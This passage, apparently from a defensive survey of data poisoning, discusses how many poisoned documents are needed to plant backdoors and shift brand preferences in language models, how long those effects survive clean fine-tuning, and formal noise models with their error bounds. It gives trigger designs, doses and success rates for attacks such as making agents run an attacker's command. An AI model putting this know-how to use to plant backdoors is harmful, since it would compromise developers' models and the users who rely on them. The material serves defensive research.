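Poison in pretraining matters to users only if its effect survives everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean data and found that the German backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to find a rule. Clean data could weaken a backdoor more in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first and 100,000 clean examples followed, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero regardless of the amount of poison.

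The amount of poison an attack needs therefore depends partly on the order of the data. Pretraining data is normally shuffled, so it is reasonable to assume that the poison is placed randomly. That assumption is less safe for fine-tuning data that arrives in batches from different contractors, if the developer trains on the batches in order.

Training aimed at the planted behavior was much more efficient. A hundred German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write such examples on purpose. But ordinary safety training does something similar for jailbreaking backdoors, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. No standard training set teaches a model to stay coherent after a particular nonsense string. This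 difference may be another reason why gibberish persisted for Zhang and colleagues and jailbreaking did not.

Souly and colleagues got the 250-document result from pretrained models that had not yet been turned into assistants. Hu and colleagues cite it as showing that backdoors survive fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate this. For a gibberish backdoor that survives fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' figure of a million tokens is a better estimate.

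### Harder behaviors

The count result also covers only two simple behaviors and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In the most relevant follow-up, Hu and colleagues tested a harder behavior, agents running an attacker's command, but in smaller models.

Hu and colleagues reduced the dose only for the version triggered by a rare string, in their 4-billion-parameter model. At 0.0005% of the training tokens, or 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of the test prompts. That share was 0.8% at twenty times the dose and 20% at 0.1% of tokens, or about 500,000 documents. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers attribute the dip to noise. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times the dose that reliably produced gibberish, and it barely produced this behavior, so a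 defender should not assume that 250 documents is the right dose for every backdoor.

Agents may still be at risk below 500,000 poisoned documents. The version with a file path as its trigger reached 92.7% at that dose, and Hu and colleagues did not test it at lower ones, so the minimum it needs could be far smaller. An attacker may also be satisfied with succeeding on 1.4% of prompts if the agent has many users and one malicious command is enough.

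Two other results suggest that future attackers could poison future models with smaller doses than those measured today. At a constant 0.1% of the same 100 billion tokens, success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The count and fraction of poison were the same, so the larger models were more vulnerable to it. The form of the poison made an even bigger difference. Documents that stated the planted rule as if it were a fact produced the 92.7% success rate, while the same amount of poison written as example conversations produced 3.2%. The estimated dose depends on the best attack researchers have tried so far, and a better attack can lower it.

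### Changing what a model believes

How the dose works is less clear for belief manipulation. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, by adding short comparisons to the pretraining data. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens. The token counts are calculated from their ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

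| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned tokens, approximately | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

The shift after pretraining grows with model size although the poisoned fraction stays the same. But larger models also trained on more data, so the largest model in the table trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The larger shift therefore may not mean that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. An experiment that fixes the fraction while the data grows cannot show whether the count or the fraction matters.

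At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on a similar number at a tenth of that rate and shifted by a similar amount, 11.1 points. This is weak evidence that the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the data, because the second model was also eleven times larger, and its greater capacity may have made up for the dilution.

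Poison meant to instill a belief about Citroën has to compete with all the clean text about Citroën, whereas poison tied to a trigger string has no competition because the string appears nowhere in the clean data. If that competition matters, the relevant fraction is the poison's share of the text on that subject, and obscure subjects would need much less poison than popular ones. Testing this would require varying the amount of clean text on a subject while holding everything else constant.

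Fine-tuning on clean instructions removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. With a hundred times as much poison (0.1% of tokens), the same model's shift was 19.0 points after pretraining but only 2.6 after fine-tuning. Differences this small could be noise, since the test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of rivals. When the poisoned comparisons had no question and answer labels, and so looked most like ordinary web text, the effect in the largest model vanished after fine-tuning (−0.3 points at 0.1%).

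The effect of belief manipulation after fine-tuning seems to shrink as models get larger, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the effect of their backdoor grew. However, Zhang and colleagues found that belief manipulation at a poisoning rate of 0.1% persisted through fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The studies used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. Until further research resolves this, a cautious defender would assume that a poisoning rate of 0.001% is enough to shift a pretrained model, and would test how much of the shift its own fine-tuning removes before relying on it.

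### Making the whole model worse

For an attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality, the fraction is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different amounts of poison and compared each with a clean model that had the same training schedule. They measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

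Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the fraction of poisoned tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* measures how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Reducing *ε* tenfold reduces the damage tenfold if *a* is 1 and a hundredfold if *a* is 2.

Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent has to be 2 if the model's loss, its average error, changes smoothly with its parameters and training has reached the best possible fit to the clean data. Imagine a model with a single parameter, *θ*. Its loss on clean data is *θ*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and its loss on poisoned data is (*θ* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Training on a mixture minimizes

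(1 − *ε*) × *θ*²/2 + *ε* × (*θ* − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at *θ* = *ε*. The poison has moved the parameter by an amount proportional to its share of the data. But the clean loss is a bowl, and the bottom of a bowl is nearly flat, so this small move costs only *ε*²/2. The proof extends the same reasoning to any number of parameters.

In the trained models, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. One obvious possibility is that developers stop training before the model reaches the minimum of its loss. The loss still has a slope at that point, so a small change in the parameters changes the loss in proportion to its size, and the exponent is 1.

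That doesn't explain an exponent between 1 and 2, for which Halder and colleagues propose a different mechanism. A model learns common patterns quickly and rare ones slowly. Longer training recovers more of the rare patterns in the clean data, but it also gives the poison more time to act on the parts of the model that the clean data barely constrains. Suppose the remaining clean error shrinks with training time *T* as *T*^(−*β*), with *β* now standing for a rate of learning, and the poison's influence grows as *T*^*γ*. At the point where the two balance, the exponent is

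*a* = 2*β* / (*β* + *γ*)

For example, if *β* is 2 and *γ* is 1, *a* is 4/3. Halder and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model and hypothesize a link to language models.

The exponent matters when estimating the damage from a low dose using measurements at a higher one. Going from 1% poison to 0.01% reduces the damage 10,000-fold with an exponent of 2, but only about 460-fold with an exponent of 4/3. If the true exponent were 4/3, a defender who assumed a smooth model, with its exponent of 2, would underestimate the damage from the smaller dose by a factor of more than 20. Any such extrapolation is uncertain, because Halder and colleagues used larger fractions of poison than backdoor studies do, and they say that very small fractions need more experiments.

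Even so, general damage probably requires more poison than any other goal. Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes 10 billion tokens, while the gibberish backdoor took 420,000 in a corpus of 260 billion.

The simplified model also suggests why the two harms behave differently. When each feature of the data has plenty of clean examples, they counteract the poison, and its influence on any one feature is proportional to its share of the examples. When a feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can completely change what the model learns about that feature. A secret trigger is the extreme case because it has no clean examples. This is an analogy, since Halder and colleagues did not study whether backdoors work, but it fits the finding that clean data hardly dilutes backdoors.

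### Some targets need less than others

The dose needed for a given harm also depends on exactly what the attacker wants to change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks that make an image classifier mislabel one particular picture. They tried to get each of 100 pictures of planes labeled as each of nine other things, such as a bird or a ship. The attacker controlled 1% of the training data, knew the model and its training method, and had eight attempts at each of the 900 combinations.

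The average success rate was 78.94%, but few combinations were close to that. The attack succeeded every time in 58.67% of them and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. An average over random targets therefore misleads a defender about both groups. The required dose may be much smaller than the 1% tested where the attack always worked, and larger where it usually failed.

Xu and colleagues could tell many of the easy targets from the hard ones without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models, checked whether each one labeled the target picture correctly after each of 40 passes through the data, and averaged the results. Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on pictures that clean models often got wrong. For pictures that clean models nearly always got right, the rate dropped to as low as 47.28% for some of the wrong labels. This makes sense, because a small amount of poison can change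 a prediction that was already close between two labels.

They conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is weaker than its average suggests. That is a good way to compare attack methods, but the easy targets matter more for estimating a dose, because an attacker who can choose among several targets will presumably choose an easy one. If the attacker has one specific goal, such as making the model repeat a false claim about a particular company, the defender can estimate the dose for that target alone.

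The main experiments used small image classifiers and an unusually well-informed attacker, so the percentages won't carry over to language models. Xu and colleagues also left out backdoors, where the difficulty of poisoning depends largely on the trigger. But they report that difficulty is similarly uneven in generative models, and the method of finding weak spots should be easy to adapt. A developer could ask several clean models the same questions about medicines, elections or its own competitors, then test small amounts of poison first on the subjects where the models disagree.

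## Translating an attacker into a formal noise model

By this stage the defender knows who can write to the training data and roughly how much poisoned data it takes to cause each harm. A description like "someone who posts comments on news sites" is too imprecise to prove a theorem about. To use a proof about poisoned data, the defender has to choose a noise model, a precise rule for what may happen to the examples before the learner receives them.

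Researchers developed most of these models for a simple task called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown rule sorts inputs into two classes, and the learner gets randomly drawn inputs with their labels and has to produce a rule that nearly always agrees with the true one. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official who searches every traveler for a while and then tries to recognize smugglers on sight. The official might accept being wrong about 20% of travelers, but want 98% confidence that one training period will get the error rate that low. A language model has a much harder task, so the results below help compare the attackers but don't bound the error of any real model.

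### Six noise models

The table compares the six models at the same noise rate, η. The last column uses the earlier example of a fine-tuning set with 100,000 examples, 200 of them about a particular medicine. It shows roughly how many true and false examples about the medicine the learner would receive at η = 1% under the worst-case attack.

| Model | What may change | Who picks the examples | What the adversary sees | True / false |
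|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Labels | Chance | There is no adversary | 198 / 2 |
| Massart noise | Labels | Chance, at odds that can differ by example | The kinds of input that occur, but not the sample | 198 / 2 |
| Agnostic noise | Labels | The adversary | The kinds of input that occur, but not the sample | 0 / 200 |
| Huber contamination | Whole examples, by addition only | Chance | The kinds of example that occur, but not the sample | 198 / 1,000 |
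| Malicious noise | Whole examples | Chance | The examples so far | 198 / 1,000 |
| Nasty noise | Whole examples | The adversary | The whole sample | 0 / 1,000 |

Angluin and Laird introduced random classification noise, which flips each label independently with the same probability, and showed that enough data overcomes it. Suppose a candidate rule differs from the true rule on a share *d* of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label is right, or because the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

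*d* × (1 − η) + (1 − *d*) × η = η + *d* × (1 − 2η)

With 10% noise, the true rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 14%. A learner with enough examples to tell 10% from 14% can choose the rule that disagrees least. If the noise rate η were one half, every rule would disagree with half the labels, and the labels would contain no information about the true rule.

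Under Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary from input to input but never exceeds a bound below one half, so the correct label is the more likely one for every input. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) traces this model to Sloan (1988) and Massart and Nédélec (2006).

In agnostic noise, which goes back to Haussler (1992) and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), the adversary chooses which fraction η of the labels to change. It can therefore mislabel every example about one small subject and leave the rest alone. In a variant called nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample before choosing.

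The remaining models let the adversary write whole examples. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, a fraction η of the data comes from a distribution of the adversary's choice and the rest is clean. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, studied an adversary that can react to earlier examples but doesn't know the later ones. For each example, a biased coin flip determines whether the adversary may replace it. Angluin and Laird report that Kearns and Li soon found that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can reach an error rate at or below the rate of malicious noise. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, removed the coin flip. Their adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace, so it can remove true examples about the medicine as well as add false ones.

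These models can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Random classification noise is a special case of Massart noise, and an adversary who can write whole examples can imitate either. Huber contamination is a special case of malicious noise, which is a special case of nasty noise. Agnostic noise is stronger than Massart noise and weaker than nasty noise, but it can't be ranked against Huber contamination or malicious noise. For example, an agnostic adversary can replace every true label about the medicine, which a malicious one can't, but a malicious adversary can add a thousand new questions about it, which an agnostic one can't.

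### Many adversaries, one budget

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, write many of these adversaries as versions of a single budget constraint. A cost function, ρ(*x*, *y*), sets the price of changing example *x* into example *y*. Leaving an example alone is free, and a forbidden change has an infinite price. The adversary may make any set of changes whose average cost over the *n* examples is at most 1:

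(1/*n*) × [ρ(*x*₁, *y*₁) + … + ρ(*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)] ≤ 1

For nasty noise, every change has a cost of 1/η. At η = 1%, each change has a cost of 100, so an adversary whose total cost is capped at the sample size can make 1,000 changes to a sample of 100,000 examples. For agnostic noise, changing a label also has a cost of 1/η, but changing an input has infinite cost. For Huber contamination, a fraction η of the sample starts out as blank slots. The adversary can fill these at zero cost, and every other change has infinite cost. Blanc and Valiant also cover an adversary who can only delete examples, by assigning a cost of 1/η to turning an example into a blank.

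A noise model must also specify what the adversary knows when it uses its corruption budget. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. An oblivious adversary has to corrupt the underlying distribution before the sample is drawn. Malicious noise falls between the two because the adversary knows the past examples but not the future ones. Blanc and Valiant proved that a learner with enough extra data can cancel most of the advantage of seeing the sample.

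Random classification noise and Massart noise don't fit this scheme, because the budget limits the average amount of corruption, whereas Massart noise limits the probability of an error on each input.

The definition also lets a defender set different prices for different sources. Suppose a set of 100,000 examples mixes user conversations with examples from contractors, and the defender judges a contractor's example to be 50 times harder to corrupt. If the price is 20 for a conversation and 1,000 for a contractor example, an adversary with a budget of 100,000 could corrupt 5,000 conversations, 100 contractor examples, or a mixture such as 2,500 conversations and 50 contractor examples. The defender could set an infinite price for examples that trusted staff wrote and stored securely.

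This approach adds up costs item by item, but real attackers often don't pay per item. Someone who buys an expired domain pays once and can then change every page on it. Against such attackers, the defender should count the domains, accounts or contractors an attacker could control, and assume that the attacker controls everything belonging to each one.

### Which model fits which attacker

| Attacker | Closest model | Why | Where the match is imperfect |
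|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labelers | Massart noise | They get labels wrong without aiming at anything, and more often on hard items | Most of them may be wrong about the hardest items, and they may share a misunderstanding |
| A dishonest labeler | Agnostic noise | They choose which labels to falsify but can't change the items | They can falsify only the items they receive |
| Someone posting comments | Huber contamination or malicious noise | They add text and remove none, and the crawler and filters decide what gets in | They choose where to post, and each comment sits inside a clean document |
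| Someone editing pages they control | Nasty noise, limited to those pages | They can delete true text as well as add false text | They can't touch anyone else's pages |
| An insider with access to the dataset | Nasty noise | They see everything and can replace any of it | Nothing fixes η, and they may be able to change more than data |

Angluin and Laird thought their model suited settings where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, noisy process labels them. They warned against using it when errors can also alter the input, as on a bad transmission line. A modern example would be software that garbles web pages while extracting their text. Even for ordinary labeling, Massart noise is usually the safer assumption, because people make more mistakes on difficult items. If most labelers are wrong about some kind of item, Massart noise no longer applies, and the defender needs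 to assume agnostic noise even though nobody is being dishonest.

The damage a dishonest labeler can do depends on how the developer assigns the work. Suppose one labeler handles 1% of the 100,000 examples. If the developer assigns items at random, about two of the 200 medicine examples will reach this person. Each label then has at most a 1% chance of being false, whatever the labeler does, which is close to Massart noise. If the developer instead sends all medical questions to the same contractor, that contractor can falsify all 200. Random assignment is therefore an easy way to weaken the adversary. It helps less when contractors write the questions as well as the answers, because they can then produce as many examples about the medicine as they like.

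For the commenters that Graf and colleagues studied, the inclusion probability corresponds to the coin flip in malicious noise. Huber contamination is enough to model an attacker who posts the same kind of comment everywhere, while malicious noise suits one who adjusts to what earlier crawls picked up. In both models, η is the share of poison in the finished training set, not the share of web pages the attacker posted on. Because a comment fills only part of a document, η is better measured in tokens than in documents.

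Malicious noise would be too weak a model for someone who edits their own pages, because it assumes that most true examples on every subject survive. The owner of the only detailed pages on an obscure subject can remove all the true examples on it. In Blanc and Valiant's terms, changes to this attacker's own pages are free and all other changes have an infinite price. The defender then does not have to guess η, because the list of who controls which pages sets the limit on what the attacker can change.

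For an insider, the defender has to choose η, and the natural choice is the largest change that would escape detection by reviewers or by a comparison with a backup copy. None of the six models covers an insider who can also edit the training code, because they describe only changes to data.

### The lowest error a learner can guarantee

When an adversary writes or relabels examples, some error remains no matter how much data the learner has. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, give the standard results for deterministic rules, which always return the same answer to the same input. The lowest achievable error is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise, which they credit to Kearns and Li, and 2η with nasty noise, which they credit to Bshouty and colleagues.

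*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains where the 2η comes from. Suppose the true rule is one of two that disagree on only one input, which makes up 2η of the data. The adversary uses its whole budget of η to change the label on half of that input's appearances. The learner then sees both labels equally often, whichever rule is true, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it will be wrong every time the input appears, which is 2η of the time.

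A malicious adversary has to outnumber the true examples because it can't relabel them. If the input makes up a share *p* of the clean data, true copies of it make up (1 − η) × *p* of the sample, and the adversary can add false copies that make up η. The two shares are equal when *p* = η/(1 − η), so the adversary can force an error of that size.

A learner can do better if its rule labels contested inputs by coin toss, because it will then be wrong on them only half the time. Blanc derived the lowest possible errors for such randomized rules.

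| Model | Deterministic rule | At η = 1% | At η = 0.00016% | Randomized rule | At η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 1.01% | 0.00016% | half of η/(1 − η) | 0.505% |
| Agnostic noise | 2η | 2% | 0.00032% | η | 1% |
| Nasty noise | 2η | 2% | 0.00032% | 1.5η, or η if the learner knows how often each input occurs | 1.5% or 1% |

For deterministic rules, the lowest achievable average error is the same under agnostic and nasty noise, so an adversary who already chooses which labels to falsify can't raise it by also rewriting inputs.

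All these figures measure error against the true labels. Blanc points out that researchers also measure agnostic error, which is error against the corrupted labels, and by that measure a learner that fits its data as well as possible already achieves about η. A developer who tests a model on held-out examples from the same dishonest labelers is using the second measure, and could see an error of 1% when the real one is 2%.

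### Why a backdoor fits inside the bound

The rate of 0.00016% in the table is the share of poisoned tokens in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Treating each token as an example is crude but gives a sense of scale. Against a nasty adversary with that budget, the best deterministic rule would be wrong on about 0.0003% of inputs, or one in 312,500. Most developers would be very happy with that error rate, yet 250 poisoned documents, at the same 0.00016% rate, made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

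The two facts are compatible because the error is averaged over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. If one input in a million contained the trigger and the backdoor worked every time, it would add 0.0001% to the average error, less than a third of what the bound allows. If no ordinary user ever typed the trigger, the backdoor would add nothing, and even a guarantee of zero average error would not rule it out. Testing with strings similar to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tried this in their experiments on language-switching and harmful requests, the models nearly always behaved normally.

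A stronger noise model doesn't help. Souly and colleagues placed their poisoned documents at random and didn't tailor them to the clean data, so a Huber adversary could do the same. A defender who assumed nasty noise would accept about twice the average error and still have no limit on the model's behavior after the trigger. The worst case behind the 2η bound involves an input that appears repeatedly in the data, but a good trigger almost never appears in clean data.

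Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure the harm directly. Their attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change the correct label, and gives them the wrong one. The attack succeeds if the learner misclassifies most inputs with the trigger but remains accurate on clean ones. For example, a poisoned spam filter might work well except on messages that contain a particular invisible mark.

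Whether such an attack can work depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a learner can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on real data. A linear classifier has this capacity if it has more features than the real data uses, because the attacker can put the trigger in an unused feature. Manoj and Blum also found learning problems where a backdoor is impossible, so the risk depends on both the learner and the data.

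### Matching the measure to the harm

Average error is a reasonable measure when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, but for belief manipulation it can mislead almost as badly as it does for backdoors. If one question in 100,000 concerns the medicine, an average error of 0.00032% could mean that 32% of the answers about it are wrong. At the same average error, every answer could be wrong for a subject that comes up less than once in 312,500 questions.

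Some theorists have therefore studied an attacker who knows which test question matters and corrupts a fraction η of the data to make the learner fail on it. Their results depend on the VC dimension, *d*, a measure of the learner's flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and Karbasi (2022) proved that the best achievable error is proportional to *d* × η when some available rule fits the clean data perfectly. When none does, the attacker can add error of about √(*d* × η), ignoring constants and logarithms, as Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*.

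Chornomaz and colleagues illustrate why flexibility matters with *d* coins, each with its own unknown bias and an equal share of the data. The learner has to predict a toss of one coin, and the attacker knows which. By using the whole budget η on that coin, the attacker can corrupt a share *d* × η of its tosses. With 20 coins and η = 1%, that is 20% of them.

At η = 0.00016%, *d* × η reaches 1 when *d* is 625,000, and beyond that point these formulas no longer limit the error. Large language models almost certainly have a larger *d*. The theory that measures error on a chosen question therefore gives them practically no guarantee, and the excellent guarantee from the theory that measures average error is irrelevant. The targeted theory also doesn't cover backdoors, because it assumes the attacker's chosen question comes from the ordinary distribution, where the trigger doesn't appear.

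### Fixed fractions and fixed counts

Most of this theory holds η fixed as the dataset grows. But if a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned items, *k*, in a dataset of *n* items, then η = *k*/*n* shrinks as the dataset grows. With 250 poisoned documents, the 2η bound fell from 0.007% for the smallest of Souly and colleagues' models to 0.00032% for the largest. That is more than a twentyfold improvement in the bound, but the attack worked equally well on both models.

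Manoj and Blum's result fits the evidence better. In their linear example, the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can be vanishingly small. They proved this four years before the experiments on large language models. However, their number grows with the VC dimension, while Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed no more poison than small ones. The results are compatible because the theorem gives a sufficient number and the true minimum may be much lower, but the theorem would be a poor way to estimate how much poison an attacker needs.

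Chornomaz and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that if η falls to zero as the sample grows, a learner can still learn under targeted poisoning anything it could learn from clean data. But the proof applies to a fixed set of available rules, and developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset. If *d* grows in proportion to *n*, then *d* × *k*/*n* depends only on the count *k*. This rough argument relies on formulas that ignore constants, but it suggests that a growing dataset doesn't by itself make targeted attacks harder.

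A defender should therefore record the poisoning budget as a count and convert it to a fraction separately for each dataset. Using the fraction from Souly and colleagues' smallest model for their largest would overstate the budget more than twentyfold.

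## What a stronger adversary costs in data and computation

A defender who assumes a stronger adversary accepts a higher minimum error, and may also need more examples or more computing time to get near that minimum. Corruption can remove so much information from the data that no computer could recover the answer. Even when enough information remains, every known way of finding the answer may take far too long. Theorists call a learner efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube.

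### Hiding the data from the attacker

Unlike an oblivious adversary, an adaptive one sees the sample before corrupting it. A developer could try to weaken attackers by keeping the training data secret, but Blanc and Valiant proved that a learner can make up for the lack of secrecy with a polynomial amount of extra data. If a learner works on *n* examples against an oblivious adversary, the developer can collect a larger set of *m* examples and, after the adaptive adversary has corrupted it, train the learner on *n* examples drawn from it at random. The outcome is almost the same as if the adversary had been oblivious.

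In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) give an example of how random subsampling can weaken an adaptive adversary. Suppose a program takes many tosses of a fair coin and outputs "yes" only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can hardly influence the output. An adaptive one can count the heads and force a "yes" by changing at most 50 tosses. But if the program uses only a random subset of the tosses, this no longer works, because the adversary doesn't know which tosses will be used.

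An adaptive adversary can still do things that no single oblivious strategy can. If it may change half the tosses, it can make the whole sample heads or tails, whichever was more common. Any subset will then be all heads or all tails, with equal probability, which no single biased coin would produce. However, an oblivious adversary could produce the same result by choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Blanc and Valiant proved that selecting a random subset reduces every adaptive adversary to roughly this kind of random choice among oblivious strategies. A learner that withstands each strategy also withstands a random choice among them.

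They conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data. In practice, the extra data their proof requires is enormous. Ignoring a constant, it needs

*m* = *n*⁴ × (ln *c*)² / *ε*⁴

where *ε* is the difference in behavior the defender will tolerate and *c* is the number of things the adversary could turn each example into. For *n* = 1,000, the first factor alone is 10¹², and setting *ε* to 0.1 multiplies that by 10,000. The factor with *c* hardly matters if the adversary can only flip a yes-or-no label. If the adversary can replace a document with any other 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that factor adds another 130 million. Even with the first factor alone, and each token counted as an example, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would only be enough for a learner that trains on about 700 of them.

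The true requirement may be much lower, since this is only what the proof needs. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a task where the adaptive adversary raises the requirement from *n* examples to about *n*^(4/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000. Blanc and Valiant found that it rises to nearly *n*², or about a million, when the task is to estimate how many different values a source can produce and the adversary may delete examples. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that the gap can be infinite when there are infinitely many possible examples, though they call their problem somewhat contrived. This difficulty doesn't arise for documents of limited length, since only finitely many are possible.

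Secrecy looks unpromising as a partial defense, given the results of Canonne and colleagues, who had suggested it could help if oblivious adversaries turned out to be weaker. They studied how to test whether the average of noisy, many-dimensional data is zero. When the number of dimensions is very large, the test needs about 1/η times as much data against an adaptive adversary as against an oblivious one, which is a hundredfold increase at η = 1%. But the method that needs less data against an oblivious adversary is too slow to use, and they give strong evidence that every efficient method needs as much data against either adversary. If the task is to estimate the average, the two adversaries are equally powerful even when computing time is unlimited.

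Depending on the task, an efficient learner may therefore need little or no extra data or computation to handle an attacker who has seen the data. These results only concern whether the attacker has seen the particular sample. The oblivious adversary still knows what kind of data the developer collects and how the learner works. Someone who posts comments on the web may know neither, and the theorems don't measure how much that ignorance helps the defender.

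Random selection also helps when a harm depends on the number of poisoned documents. If a corpus contains 250 of them and the developer trains on a random tenth of the corpus, about 25 will remain, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the developer also loses nine tenths of the clean data, and an attacker who can place ten times as many documents cancels the benefit.

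### Assuming a slightly larger budget

The size of an adversary's budget can matter more than what the adversary knows. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced a corrupted sample. Up to a constant factor, the task needed no more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one with a very slightly larger η, and no more against an adversary who replaces examples than against one who only adds them at twice the rate.

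For some pairs of distributions, though, even a very small relative increase in η raised the amount of data needed by a polynomial factor. A defender who slightly overestimates η may therefore have to collect far more data than necessary. Slightly underestimating it can be worse, because the test can become no better than chance, however much data the defender collects. Vallinayagam and colleagues chose these distributions to show how severe this sensitivity can be, so most tasks are probably less sensitive. Still, a defender who is unsure whether to assume additions or replacements might do better to spend the time estimating η.

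### Letting the attacker choose the examples

Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace only randomly selected examples, while under nasty noise it chooses which ones to replace. The difference matters little if the learner has unlimited computing time, because it can search all the available rules for the one that agrees with the most labels. Its error will then be at most a constant multiple of η under either model. Blanc and colleagues therefore asked how much the difference matters for a computationally efficient learner.

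It costs very little if the learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Suppose an efficient learner has error *e* under malicious noise at rate η. Blanc and colleagues proved that another efficient learner can then achieve an error of at most

1.01 × (*e* × (1 − η) + η)

under nasty noise at the same rate. At η = 1%, a learner with the lowest possible malicious-noise error, 1.01%, becomes one with an error of 2.02% under nasty noise, almost exactly the minimum.

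The nasty adversary has the extra power to remove true examples of its choice. Removing most of the true examples about a medicine has the same effect as drawing the data from a distribution in which people rarely ask about it. A learner that works for every distribution also works for that one. Its guarantee then applies to a slightly different mix of questions, which adds at most η to the error on the original mix. The nasty adversary also sees the whole sample, but Blanc and Valiant's random selection counters this advantage.

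The argument fails if the learner only has to work for one known distribution, because a sample with examples removed no longer comes from that distribution. The gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any factor *r*, Blanc and colleagues constructed a problem that an efficient learner can solve with malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/*r*. Like modern cryptography, the proof depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

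Their construction hides a secret key in the data. Some labels contain an encoded version of the key, with many copies of each bit, and the rest look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can't choose to remove the true copies of a bit, so it has to add copies with the opposite label. The learner then sees both labels on the same input and can treat that bit as missing. The code lets it recover the key even when many bits are missing. A nasty adversary can replace the true copies, which leaves a wrong bit and no sign of tampering. Because the encoded key contains few ones, a small budget can turn them all into zeros, and every key then looks the same.

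A learner that ignores contradictions can't use this clue. Blanc and colleagues define such a learner as one whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels. A malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one against this learner by adding two examples for each true one the nasty adversary would replace, one to cancel it and another to take its place. An efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can therefore be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Blanc and colleagues also proved, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the factor of two is best possible in general.

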